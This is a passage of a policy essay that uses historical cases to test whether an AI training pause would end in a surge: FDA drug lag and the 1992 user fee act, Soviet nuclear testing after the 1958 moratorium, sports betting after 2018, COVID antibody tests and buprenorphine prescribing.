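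### Peltzman's estimate of lost innovation

Delay may also mean that companies never develop some products. Peltzman, an economist, estimated how many drugs the amendments had kept from the market. His model treats companies as filling a gap between the number of drug formulas they want to sell and the number already available:

n = k(N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N is the number available at the start of the year, and N* is the number companies want, which depends on earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors. Companies close a share k of the gap between N and N* each year. Peltzman fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about two-thirds. The model explained 80% of the variation in new drugs, including a fall from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments.

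The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual number was about 16. Peltzman attributed the entire difference to the amendments.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 yearly observations, because the difference would also include the effects of anything else that changed in 1962. The size of the fall also depends on how new drugs are counted. In Peltzman's data, which came from a commercial firm, new drugs fell 61%, from 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. The FDA's own table counts new molecular entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market. By that count, approvals fell 30%, from 19.0 a year to 13.3.

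Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs had been worth having. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but before 1962 demand barely fell over a drug's first four years. From this he calculated that one year's new drugs had given buyers $43 million of benefit in the first year and wasted only $0.4 million. He estimated the net cost of the amendments at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions.

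Hospital sales offer a check on whether hype drove demand, because hospitals' specialist committees should be harder to fool. A year after launch, drugs from before the amendments had 14.0% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but only 5.6% inside. By the fourth year, the shares were 13.6% outside and 11.8% inside, which weakens the case that the early gap reflected hype.

Peltzman's calculation is weakest in assuming that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so a useless medicine can keep its reputation for years. A later government review judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 pre-1962 products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of $0.4 million in waste. The calculation also leaves out safety, the other purpose of the amendments.

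### Lives lost to waiting and harms avoided

If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, delaying it by 1.9 years leads to 1,900 deaths it would have prevented. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while such drugs kept appearing in Britain, even though heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States. Cato is a think tank that favours less regulation, and the decade without approvals does not by itself show how many people died for lack of the new drugs, since older ones were on sale.

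The heart drug practolol shows how slow approval can both prevent and cause harm. Britain allowed it in 1970, and a large trial found that it reduced deaths after heart attacks. It also damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The United States avoided those injuries because it never approved the drug. But the FDA did not approve any drug of that type for preventing deaths after a heart attack until 1981, though safer ones had been available for years.

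Most drugs that pass review turn out to be acceptable. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report from the investigative arm of Congress, counted 193 new molecular entities that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992. Companies later withdrew six, about 3%, for safety reasons. For the other 97%, delay meant patients went without a drug that stayed on the market.

Lag also let American regulators learn, in Gans's terms, from real use without allowing any at home, because British patients had taken many of the drugs first. That advantage had largely gone by 1996 to 1998, when 49% of the new drugs approved in the United States were launched there first. FDA officials told GAO that problems too rare to appear in trials were now more likely to surface among American patients. A country that ends its lag gets treatments earlier but takes on some of the risk of going first.

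### The 1992 Act

By the early 1990s, the FDA's review was the source of delay that Congress could most easily change. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, reports that scholars blamed the delay partly on the agency's fear of approving a drug that later caused a tragedy. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug, while the patients who die waiting for a good one are seldom identified. The agency was also short of reviewers.

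The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. The review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001.

In return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to act within 12 months on 55% of the new-product applications it received in fiscal year 1994, and the target rose in steps to 90% for 1997. The FDA acted on 93% of the 1994 applications in time. But to act on an application, it only had to send a full response, which could be a list of faults. Approval could come much later, after the company had corrected them.

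Review was also only the last stage before approval. Peltzman used an estimate that, before 1962, a new drug took about two years to get from its first tests on people to approval. *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?* (Cockburn, 2007) puts human trials at five to 11 years and review at six months to two years. The 1992 Act therefore released the drugs waiting at the end of the process but left most of the regulatory delay in place.

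*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) studied 662 approved drugs and found that the average time from application to approval fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. It had already been falling by about 1.7% a year, and on that trend would have reached 20.4 months anyway. So the Act accounts for about six of the ten months saved, mostly in its first five years. This estimate adjusts for changes in the mix of drugs, such as the growing number of AIDS medicines that the FDA gave priority, but it assumes that the old trend would have continued.

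### How much of the 1996 peak was backlog

The FDA approved 53 new molecular entities in 1996, nearly twice as many as the year before. The table shows averages of the agency's yearly counts. Figures from 2004 onwards include some biological medicines that earlier figures exclude.

| Years | New molecular entities approved per year |
|---|---|
| 1985–1992 | 24.1 |
| 1993–1995 | 25.0 |
| 1996 | 53 |
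| 1997 | 39 |
| 1998–2003 | 25.7 |
| 2004–2013 | 26.5 |
| 2014–2022 | 44.6 |

The overdue applications themselves cannot explain much of this apparent release of delayed drugs. When the Act took effect, 34 applications for new drugs had passed their deadline. FDA told Congress in 1995 that it had acted on all of them by July of that year. It had approved 21, and companies had withdrawn five, so it could have approved at most eight of them in 1996.

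A second kind of backlog consisted of applications that were in the queue but not overdue. When the queue speeds up, drugs from two years' worth of applications can come out in one year. Suppose companies file 35 successful applications a year and the FDA cuts the approval time by six months. About 17 extra drugs are approved during the transition, and the yearly total then returns to 35. The size of the jump is the yearly flow multiplied by the time saved, regardless of how long the rule has been in force.

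Cockburn uses the model by Berndt and colleagues to estimate approvals without the Act. Cockburn's figures are for fiscal years and include biological medicines, so the peak with the Act is 62 rather than 53. Without the Act, approvals would have peaked two years later at 55, about a ninth lower.

| By the end of fiscal year | Approvals since 1992 with the Act | Estimate without it | Difference |
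|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 220 | 187 | 33 |
| 2002 | 389 | 376 | 13 |

Twenty of the 33 drugs that the Act had brought forward by 1997 would have arrived by 2002 anyway. Approvals overshot their usual pace for two years and then fell back to it, but patients still got each drug sooner.

Most of the peak came instead from an unusual number of good applications. The model takes the number and timing of applications as given, so it cannot show whether the Act also caused these applications. It may have, because the prospect of a quick answer gave companies a reason to finish late-stage projects. The agency received 128 new drug applications in 1997, up from 99 in 1993. Their quality also improved, according to FDA's *Performance Report* (1996). The agency refused 34 applications as incomplete in the 1993 fiscal year and only six in 1996. The share that received a favourable first decision rose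 from 48% to 67% in a single year. The agency had an interest in presenting the Act as a success, but these figures are counts of its own decisions.

If the Act led companies to apply earlier, it caused more than a ninth of the peak, and pressure to use the new, faster reviews contributed as much as the old queue did. AI developers would probably respond similarly if a government announced faster approvals for models, because they decide when a model is ready to submit.

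Approvals then fell back to an average of 25.7 a year from 1998 to 2003, close to the 24.1 before the Act. Newspapers measured the decline from 1996 and reported a collapse in the industry's productivity. Cockburn calls the collapse partly a statistical mirage, and finds no clear break in the long-run rise in approvals once the Act's effects are set aside. The higher numbers after 2013 came two decades too late to be a release of the old backlog.

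The FDA could not have released all the delayed drugs at once, because it had to hire and train reviewers, and many left for better-paid jobs in industry. By September 1995 it had hired 1,023 people for a net gain of 399. The shortage of reviewers spread the release of the drugs over about five years.

### Whether faster approval did more harm

GAO compared how often companies later withdrew drugs for safety reasons. The counts of withdrawn drugs below follow from its percentages and lists.

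| Year of approval | New drugs approved | Later withdrawn for safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1992 | 193 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 1993–2000 | 259 | 9 | 3.5% |
| 1993–1996 only | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1997–2000 only | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |

The FDA objected that the eight-year comparison shows no real increase and that the four-year figures rest on a handful of drugs. GAO accepted that the numbers were small but stood by its analysis. The objection is a good one, because GAO's nine withdrawals appear to include Redux, a weight-loss drug that was not a new molecular entity. Without it, the share is 3.1%, the same as before the Act. But the later drugs had been on sale for less time, and more were withdrawn afterward, including the painkiller Vioxx, which was approved in 1999 and left the market in 2004.

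According to GAO's list, none of the 53 new molecular entities approved in 1996, the peak year, had left the market for safety reasons by the end of 2001, but five of the 39 approved in 1997 had. Of those five, the diabetes drug Rezulin had passed review in six months, while the painkiller Duract had taken almost 28 months. If a hurried surge of approvals had caused the withdrawals, they should have been most common among the 1996 drugs.

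Withdrawals are a crude measure of harm, partly because they depend on what other treatments are available. Rezulin caused deaths from liver failure but stayed on sale until safer alternatives existed. The antibiotic Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports of harm because doctors had other choices. A drug can also do a great deal of damage and never be withdrawn.

Berndt and colleagues later found that the share of new drugs withdrawn did not change after the Act. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) instead examined reports of serious adverse reactions to drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, adjusting for each drug's number of users and novelty, whether other countries had used it first, and the patients' age and sex. Drugs with faster reviews had more reactions that put patients in hospital, and deaths rose by about 11%. User fees made little difference once review speed was accounted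 for, which suggests that speed itself was the cause.

But doctors and patients report to the FDA voluntarily, and drugs in the news attract more reports. Fast-reviewed drugs also tend to treat the sickest patients and have the newest mechanisms. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found more serious events among more novel drugs, which the agency often gives priority. Olson's controls account for much of this, but perhaps not all, because a patient's condition is harder to record than a review time.

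Another study by Berndt's group, led by the economist Tomas Philipson and published in 2008, estimated that earlier access under the Act was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The first figure converts buyers' and companies' economic gains into life-years and does not count patients saved. The second covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out the reactions that Olson measured. Moderate errors would not reverse a gap this wide, but the two figures measure different things.

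#### Deadlines

Even a reviewer with enough time may rush as a deadline approaches. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn argued in 2008 that this was happening at the FDA. The trade magazine MM+M reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

FDA staff could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study had put many drugs in the wrong group. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published a correction, in which 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems. He maintained his conclusion and said the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains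 Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Even the corrected figure has two possible explanations. Reviewers may have approved doubtful drugs to meet the deadline, or doubtful drugs may have needed all the time available, in which case the deadline would be harmless.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this problem by studying dates unrelated to the drug. In many countries, approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, although no law requires it. Drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including deaths, and the number is highest for the most rushed approvals. There is no particular reason for difficult applications to cluster around these dates, so rushing is the likelier explanation.

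This finding is relevant to releases generally, because each product may get less attention when many reach a small group of reviewers together. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* proposes spreading approvals more evenly through the year, or putting some of the drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second look.

A 2014 study in *Health Affairs* estimated that drugs approved since 1992 had a one in three chance of receiving the FDA's most serious warning or leaving the market within 25 years, according to PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals*. The figure is partly a projection, since only 22 years had passed. More warnings may also mean that the FDA had become more willing to issue them.

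On the evidence of these studies, faster review probably caused some extra harm per drug, but patients gained more from earlier treatment. The studies offer little evidence that the burst of approvals in 1996 was itself dangerous. One avoidable fault was that the Act sped up approvals but left the monitoring of drugs already on sale to compete for other funds. Until 2002 the law barred the FDA from spending the fees on that monitoring, while reviews took a growing share of the agency's budget. Congress then allowed it, and the agency planned to spend $71 million on it over five years.

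### From approval to use

Approval lets doctors prescribe a drug, but they still have to hear of it, insurers have to pay for it, and it has to compete with drugs that patients already take. In Peltzman's data from the 1960s, each important new drug made up about 0.1% of all prescriptions a year after its launch. At that rate, the 25 extra drugs of 1996 would have made up only about 2.5% of prescriptions a year later, and many of those would have replaced prescriptions for other medicines.

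Total prescriptions did not jump. American pharmacists dispensed 1.9 billion in 1992, 2.4 billion in 1997 and 3.1 billion in 2001, according to GAO. The total grew about 5% a year and then about 7%, in a period when the number of new drugs briefly doubled. Telehealth visits in traditional Medicare, by comparison, rose 63-fold in a year.

Heavy marketing could make use rise much faster. Merck advertised Vioxx directly to the public, and some 20 million Americans took it in the five years before a trial linked it to heart attacks and the company withdrew it. Mass use of the appetite suppressant Pondimin had little to do with its approval in 1973. Use grew rapidly in the 1990s, when doctors began prescribing it for long-term weight loss with another drug, a combination the FDA had never approved. Its maker withdrew it in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

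The 1992 Act also sped up the FDA's review without removing it, whereas in March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests before it had reviewed them. Even after a faster review, an AI model would differ from most drugs because its developer can advertise and deliver it to millions of existing customers on the day of approval. Its adoption could therefore look more like Vioxx's than a typical medicine's.

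### Japan and the latest American programmes

Japan's drug lag was longer than America's had been. In the mid-2000s, new medicines typically reached Japanese patients several years after their first launch elsewhere. From 2007 the government greatly increased the number of reviewers, and the usual review time fell to about a year, close to the FDA's.

Faster reviews left part of the lag in place because many foreign companies now apply late in Japan or not at all. They need Japanese trial data and expect lower prices there. In 2023 Japan's health ministry counted 143 drugs that American or European regulators had approved and Japan had not. For 86 of them, no company had begun development in Japan, so regulators had no application to review.

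In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, promising decisions within one to two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve, on selected drugs that serve national priorities. It named the first recipients that October. The 1992 Act paid for a larger staff to review every application sooner, whereas the vouchers give priority to a few. The health department also announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA in 2025, though it said these would spare drug reviewers.

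A few chosen drugs cannot produce a peak like that of 1996. In July 2025, before the first vouchers, the Congressional Budget Office expected about 44 new drugs a year under existing law, roughly the average since 2014 (CBO 2025). The risk is that voucher reviews leave far less time for a second look than the six months the FDA's goals under the 1992 Act allowed for priority drugs. According to GAO, most adverse effects come to light in a drug's first two to three years on the market, so the safety record of the first voucher drugs will not be clear before about 2028.

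## Other bans and pauses that ended

The claim about stored pressure applies more directly to a complete ban or pause that later ends, such as Prohibition, than to drug approval, which slows each new medicine but never stops them all. A researcher who examined several hundred graphs of technological progress found hardly any surges after such halts. But Soviet nuclear testing and American sports betting surged when their restrictions ended, while use of an addiction medicine barely changed after Congress abolished the special licence to prescribe it.

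### A search for past overhangs

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger investigated for AI Impacts whether other technologies had ever gone through an overhang like the compute overhang that opponents of an AI pause predict. He used the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced, and 21 case studies from AI Impacts' own research on sudden progress, most of which track record performance. Heninger looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth back to the trend. Where he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Engines are an input to cars, as chips are to AI.

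He found one partial match. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned factories to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then climbed very fast for two years before stalling again, never quite reaching the level projected from the 1920 to 1940 trend.

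The engines kept improving while the record stood unchanged, as chips might during an AI pause. But racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts could not slow engine development, whereas a halt in AI training might slow the development of chips. Record attempts also attract little money, and Heninger suggests that in a better-funded field somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier, making the jump smaller. The war explains only the first six years of the 24-year pause.

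Two other graphs had the shape expected from a delay and sudden release, but no outside rule had held back either technology. Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up because one generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators advanced in steps, as physicists reached the limits of one design and then found another.

Heninger also looked for bans that governments had reversed. His main example is Prohibition, which lasted in the United States from 1920 to 1933. American industry became much more efficient in those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so cheap alcohol might have flooded the market after repeal. He could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after repeal than before the ban.

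His consumption figures come from a 1991 paper by the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, who estimated drinking during the ban from records such as deaths and arrests. Consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then recovered to 60% or 70% within several years as the illegal trade grew. Just after repeal it was about the same as in the last years of the ban, and it took roughly another decade to regain its old level. These estimates suggest that drinking didn't jump after repeal because bootleggers had already met most of the pent-up demand. Repeal was also incomplete, because each state could keep its own ban, and Mississippi did so until 1966.

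Heninger's other example is nuclear power, where even advocates of lighter regulation do not expect an overhang. Some readers replied that nuclear power is a clear case of overhang, because engineers have designed several better generations of reactors that utilities have mostly not built. One of these readers expected relaxing the rules to bring slow growth at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster growth later. If so, there is a stock of unused designs, but the supply condition fails and the release would be gradual.

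Another reader proposed the US Navy as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' warships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By that reader's count, which gives small carriers less weight, the United States went from the equivalent of about seven large aircraft carriers at the start of its war with Japan to about 61 in 1945. Heninger found that the data on fleet sizes were unreliable, in places apparently wrong by a factor of ten. Among the great powers, the data showed signs of an overhang only for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one. The treaty had also ended five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so the war explains the timing of the building programme much better than the end of the limits does.

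### Why full repeals are rare

Heninger explains the lack of examples partly by AI Impacts' point that governments seldom repeal a ban outright. Lawmakers have a strong incentive to answer a problem with a new rule and little incentive to repeal an old one, a tendency that legal scholars call the regulatory ratchet. He cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on state referendums that voters decided by small margins. The share of these policies still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and stayed there, even a century after the vote. Republicans campaigned for years against Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, but when they controlled the whole federal government, the biggest change they managed was to cut one of its penalties to zero.

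These examples support the claim that repeal is difficult, but the referendum figures also mean that about 60% of the policies ended, most within a few decades, so endings are common enough to matter. The ratchet affects only how often bans end in full, and a regulator who has decided to lift one still needs to know what will happen next.

### What the search could miss

The search found no good example of overhang, but it is weaker evidence against surges in use than against surges in technical progress. Heninger's data mostly cover costs, output and record performance. The surge in Medicare telehealth would barely appear in such data, because patients used telephones they already owned. Yearly figures can also hide a surge that lasts a few weeks. Few figures exist for strictly banned technologies, so such databases contain mostly technologies that nobody banned.

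Heninger also reports how many graphs he examined but not how many included a pause with an outside cause, and only those could have shown an overhang. Suppose there were ten such pauses, and none was followed by a full recovery to the old trend. If the true chance of such a recovery were 26%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten cases could therefore rule out that pauses usually end in a surge, but not that one in five does.

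### The pause in nuclear testing

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The pause was voluntary, and no inspectors checked it. France was not part of it and tested its first weapon in 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September.

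The table's count of all Soviet tests is the official Russian count, as reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Its figures for Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands that were the main Soviet test site for large bombs, come from *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005). A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

| Year | All Soviet tests | Atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya | Their total yield (megatons) |
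|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1958 | 34 | 24 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 24 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 79 | 35 | 132.7 |
| 1963 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the Soviet Union had kept testing at its 1958 rate, it would have held 136 tests from 1959 to 1962. It held 138, all in the last 16 months, so it caught up almost exactly in number of tests. However, 1958 may be a misleading baseline, because governments had reason to hurry tests through before the pause began. At the average rate of 1957 and 1958, the Soviet total would have been 100, so the surge would count as overshoot. In explosive power, the surge was overshoot on either baseline. Four years at the 1958 rate would have released about 65 megatons at Novaya Zemlya, and the actual figure was 219.

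#### What had built up

Some of what built up during the pause was technical. Wellerstein (2021) writes in *An unearthly spectacle*, a history of the largest Soviet bomb, that both countries' arsenals kept growing during the pause but that the lack of tests held back new warhead designs. Soviet physicists had tested a much more efficient type of hydrogen bomb in February 1958, only months before the pause, and had little time to develop it. Khalturin and colleagues report that the Soviet Union used the pause to build a new test area on Novaya Zemlya for bombs of around 100 megatons. Scoville, an American official, estimated in a discussion published in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* that Soviet design work had continued vigorously since 1958 and that practical preparations for the tests had probably begun in spring 1961.

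The 50-megaton bomb of October 1961, later nicknamed Tsar Bomba, came only partly from this stock. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume, and they designed and built the bomb over the next four months. They used the 1958 design principle and a huge casing left over from a project abandoned before the pause. The design was for 100 megatons, but Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge, halved the bomb's power to reduce the fallout. The other 23 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya that autumn were on average roughly twice as powerful as those of 1958.

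Khrushchev's reasons for resuming were largely political. In his memoirs he blamed pressure from scientists and the military, but Wellerstein considers the Berlin crisis the real trigger. Khrushchev also wanted to look tough to the new American president, John F. Kennedy, at a time when the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only one who objected openly at the July meeting, arguing that new tests would gain little technically and would damage international security. Kennedy thought the Soviet tests had technical value. In his address explaining why American tests would resume, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that more than half of the Soviet tests were for developing new weapons. Kennedy was defending his own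 decision, and Sakharov was arguing against a series that Khrushchev had already ordered, so neither is a neutral judge of how much useful testing the pause had delayed.

As with telehealth in 2020, an emergency coincided with the end of the restriction, and both contributed to the size of the surge. The Berlin crisis would probably have increased Soviet testing even without the pause.

#### Why the Americans were slower

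The United States resumed testing more slowly after the same pause ended. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September 1961 and ordered preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November, but the atmospheric tests could not begin until late April 1962. Time magazine reported that the operation needed 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships. The operation's scientific director, William Ogle, told the magazine that such preparations normally took two years and that his team was cutting corners on organisation and bookkeeping, but not on safety.

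Kennedy explained the difference in his March address. He said a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep a large laboratory on alert until another country broke an agreement. His administration had studied the idea and found it impossible. Meanwhile, American weapons researchers had reanalysed the 1958 data until they could learn nothing more from it. This fits AI Impacts' argument that a pause disperses talent, but only on the side that kept to the spirit of the agreement. The pressure a pause builds up therefore depends on what each participant does during it, and a participant who prepares in secret can surge while the others are still reassembling their teams. A voluntary pause on AI training would raise the same problem, because a company could keep buying chips and improving its algorithms without breaking its promise.

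After 353 negotiating sessions in Geneva, Kennedy promised never again to offer a pause without inspections.

#### The harm from the tests

Fallout was the main physical harm. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States exploded 176 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere with a combined yield of 264 megatons, according to von Hippel (2022), *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. That is 60% of the yield of all atmospheric tests ever held. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a survey by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, estimates that the average dose from testing peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources.

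The explosions created radioactive carbon, which gives everyone a small dose and decays so slowly that most of the exposure is still to come. Von Hippel estimates that the carbon from all atmospheric testing will cause between 1.3 million and 5.2 million serious health effects, mostly cancers, over thousands of years. If these are divided among the tests in proportion to explosive yield, the tests of 1961 and 1962 account for roughly 0.8 million to 3.1 million. The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, and no one could detect these cases among all other cancers.

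This harm depends on the total yield of the tests and hardly at all on their pace. The same 264 megatons spread evenly over four years would have produced about as much radioactive carbon. The pause therefore increased the harm only if it led the two governments to explode more megatons in total than they otherwise would have.

The surge also helped bring about a stricter rule. Protests against fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 led the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain to ban all but underground tests in 1963. The Soviet Union held no tests that year and nine in 1964. Sakharov, who had hoped the 1961 tests would be the last in the atmosphere, urged the Soviet leadership to accept the treaty.

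### Sports betting after 2018

In 1992 Congress barred the states from authorising sports betting. Nevada could continue as before, and three other states kept limited exemptions. The Supreme Court struck down the law on 14 May 2018, in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, because the federal government may not dictate what states legislate. The ruling ended the national ban at once but did not itself legalise betting, so the restrictions ended state by state as each passed its own law.

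Customers and technology built up during those 26 years. When the ban began, a bettor had to go to a casino or find a bookmaker. By 2018 most adults had smartphones, and European bookmakers had years of experience with online betting. The American companies DraftKings and FanDuel had many customers for fantasy sports, in which people pay to compete with imaginary teams of real players. Within two weeks of the ruling, the Irish bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair agreed to merge its American business with FanDuel.

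Legal sports bets rose from $4.9 billion in 2017 to $121.1 billion in 2023, according to a 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. This is growth of about 70% a year, and 94% of the money in 2023 was bet online. By 2024, 38 states had legal sports betting.

The national curve is smoother than the curves for individual states. New York had allowed betting in a few casinos far from New York City since 2019, with modest results. In January 2022 it allowed betting by phone, and gamblers placed more than $1.6 billion of bets in the first month. Until then, the need to travel to a casino had been the main obstacle for most people.

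#### How much of it was new

Americans had also been betting illegally, but the amount is very uncertain. Before the ruling, the casino industry's lobby group argued for legalisation using an estimate of about $150 billion a year. If that estimate was right, legal betting in 2023 was still smaller than the old illegal market, and much of the surge could be existing gamblers switching to legal bookmakers.

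Evidence from household finances suggests that much of the betting after legalisation was new. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) tracked households' bank and card transactions as states legalised online betting at different times. They found that people's savings fell because they bet money they would otherwise have invested, rather than cutting back on other gambling or spending. But bank records do not show cash bets with illegal bookmakers, so the study probably misses some switching from illegal to legal betting.

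#### Debt and problem gambling

The harm was greatest among households that were already short of money. Baker and colleagues found that these households took on more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, compared credit records in states that legalised at different times. The average credit score fell by only about 0.3%, but bankruptcies and debts sent to collection agencies rose substantially, and the effects were much stronger where people could bet online. Bankruptcy is rare, so even a large percentage rise affects few households, but the damage to them is serious and barely changes the average credit score.

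The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study found that internet searches for help with gambling addiction were 23% higher after the ruling than the earlier trend predicted. Searches are a rough measure of addiction, partly because betting advertisements carry helpline numbers and may prompt people to look them up. But the rise fits the financial evidence.

These harms come mainly from how many people bet and how easily they can do it, so a slower spread would have delayed many of them rather than prevented them. Gradual legalisation could still have helped if late states had learned from early ones, but they had little evidence to learn from because debt takes time to turn into bankruptcy. When Hollenbeck and colleagues published their results in 2024, 38 states had already legalised. Likewise, releasing an AI system in stages reduces harm only if the stages last longer than the harm takes to appear.

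### Coronavirus antibody tests

An antibody test detects proteins in the blood that the immune system makes after an infection, so it can show who has already had a disease. When the US government declared an emergency over COVID-19 in February 2020, companies needed the FDA's authorisation to sell tests for the new virus. On 16 March the agency exempted antibody tests, so a company could sell one after checking its accuracy itself, notifying the agency and stating on the label that the agency had not reviewed it.

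The delay had lasted about six weeks, and scientists had identified the virus only in January, so manufacturers cannot have built up a large stock of finished products. But manufacturers around the world already knew how to make cheap strip tests for antibodies, and millions of people wanted to know whether they had been infected. By early May, well over a hundred antibody tests were on sale in the United States, and the FDA had authorised only 12.

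Some of the antibody tests were poor. In 2020, a team led by Jeffrey Whitman reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that it had tried 12 tests on blood donated before the pandemic, which could not contain antibodies to the new virus. The best tests made no errors, but the worst reported antibodies in about 16% of the samples.

An error rate of 16% can make most positive results wrong when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have had the virus and the test detects 45 of them. It also wrongly detects antibodies in about 149 of the other 950, so fewer than one positive result in four is correct. Someone who trusts a false positive may believe they are immune and take fewer precautions.

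On 4 May the FDA changed the policy. Companies had to apply for authorisation within ten business days, and tests had to detect antibodies in at least 90% of people who had them and come back negative for at least 95% of those who did not. Under the same assumptions, about half of the positive results from a test that just met this standard would still be wrong. Later that month the agency published a list of more than two dozen tests that companies should no longer sell. In 2021 two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, acknowledged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed. The number of infections that resulted from false reassurance is unknown.

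This surge was not a release of stored pressure. If the FDA had never required authorisation, the same companies would have launched the same tests at about the same time. Removing the review caused the harm, and the six-week delay added little to it.

The delay may still have contributed by creating political pressure. In February 2020 critics had blamed the FDA for slowing down laboratories that were developing tests for current infections, and the agency loosened its rules repeatedly over the following weeks. An agency criticized for being slow has a reason to lift a rule faster and more completely than it otherwise would, so delay can lead to a careless release even when only public anger has built up. AI regulators might face similar pressure if a rival country were visibly benefiting from a model they had held back.

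### The licence to prescribe buprenorphine

Buprenorphine, the opioid addiction medicine that some patients began by telehealth during the pandemic, was subject to a second restriction. A 2000 law required doctors to complete eight hours of training and get a special federal licence, known as the X-waiver, before prescribing it for addiction. At first each doctor could treat no more than 30 such patients at a time. *Barriers and facilitators to prescribing buprenorphine for treating opioid use disorder* describes these terms as a compromise between widening treatment and preventing misuse of the drug. Doctors could prescribe stronger opioids for pain without the waiver.

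If the licence to prescribe buprenorphine kept patients from treatment, a large unmet demand should have built up, because most Americans with an opioid addiction were not receiving medication for it and overdose deaths had risen sharply. Congress abolished the licence completely and at once in January 2023, so any clinician who could prescribe controlled drugs could then prescribe buprenorphine.

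The figures below come from the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*, which reports a study of national prescription data.

| | December 2022 | December 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians prescribing buprenorphine | about 42,100 | 53,600 | +27% |
| Patients starting treatment that month | 46,500 | 48,200 | +4% |

The number of patients treated each month stayed close to its 2022 level of between 810,000 and 830,000. The average number of patients per prescriber therefore fell from about 20 before the change to about 15 after it. The new prescribers either treated very few people or took over patients who already had a doctor.

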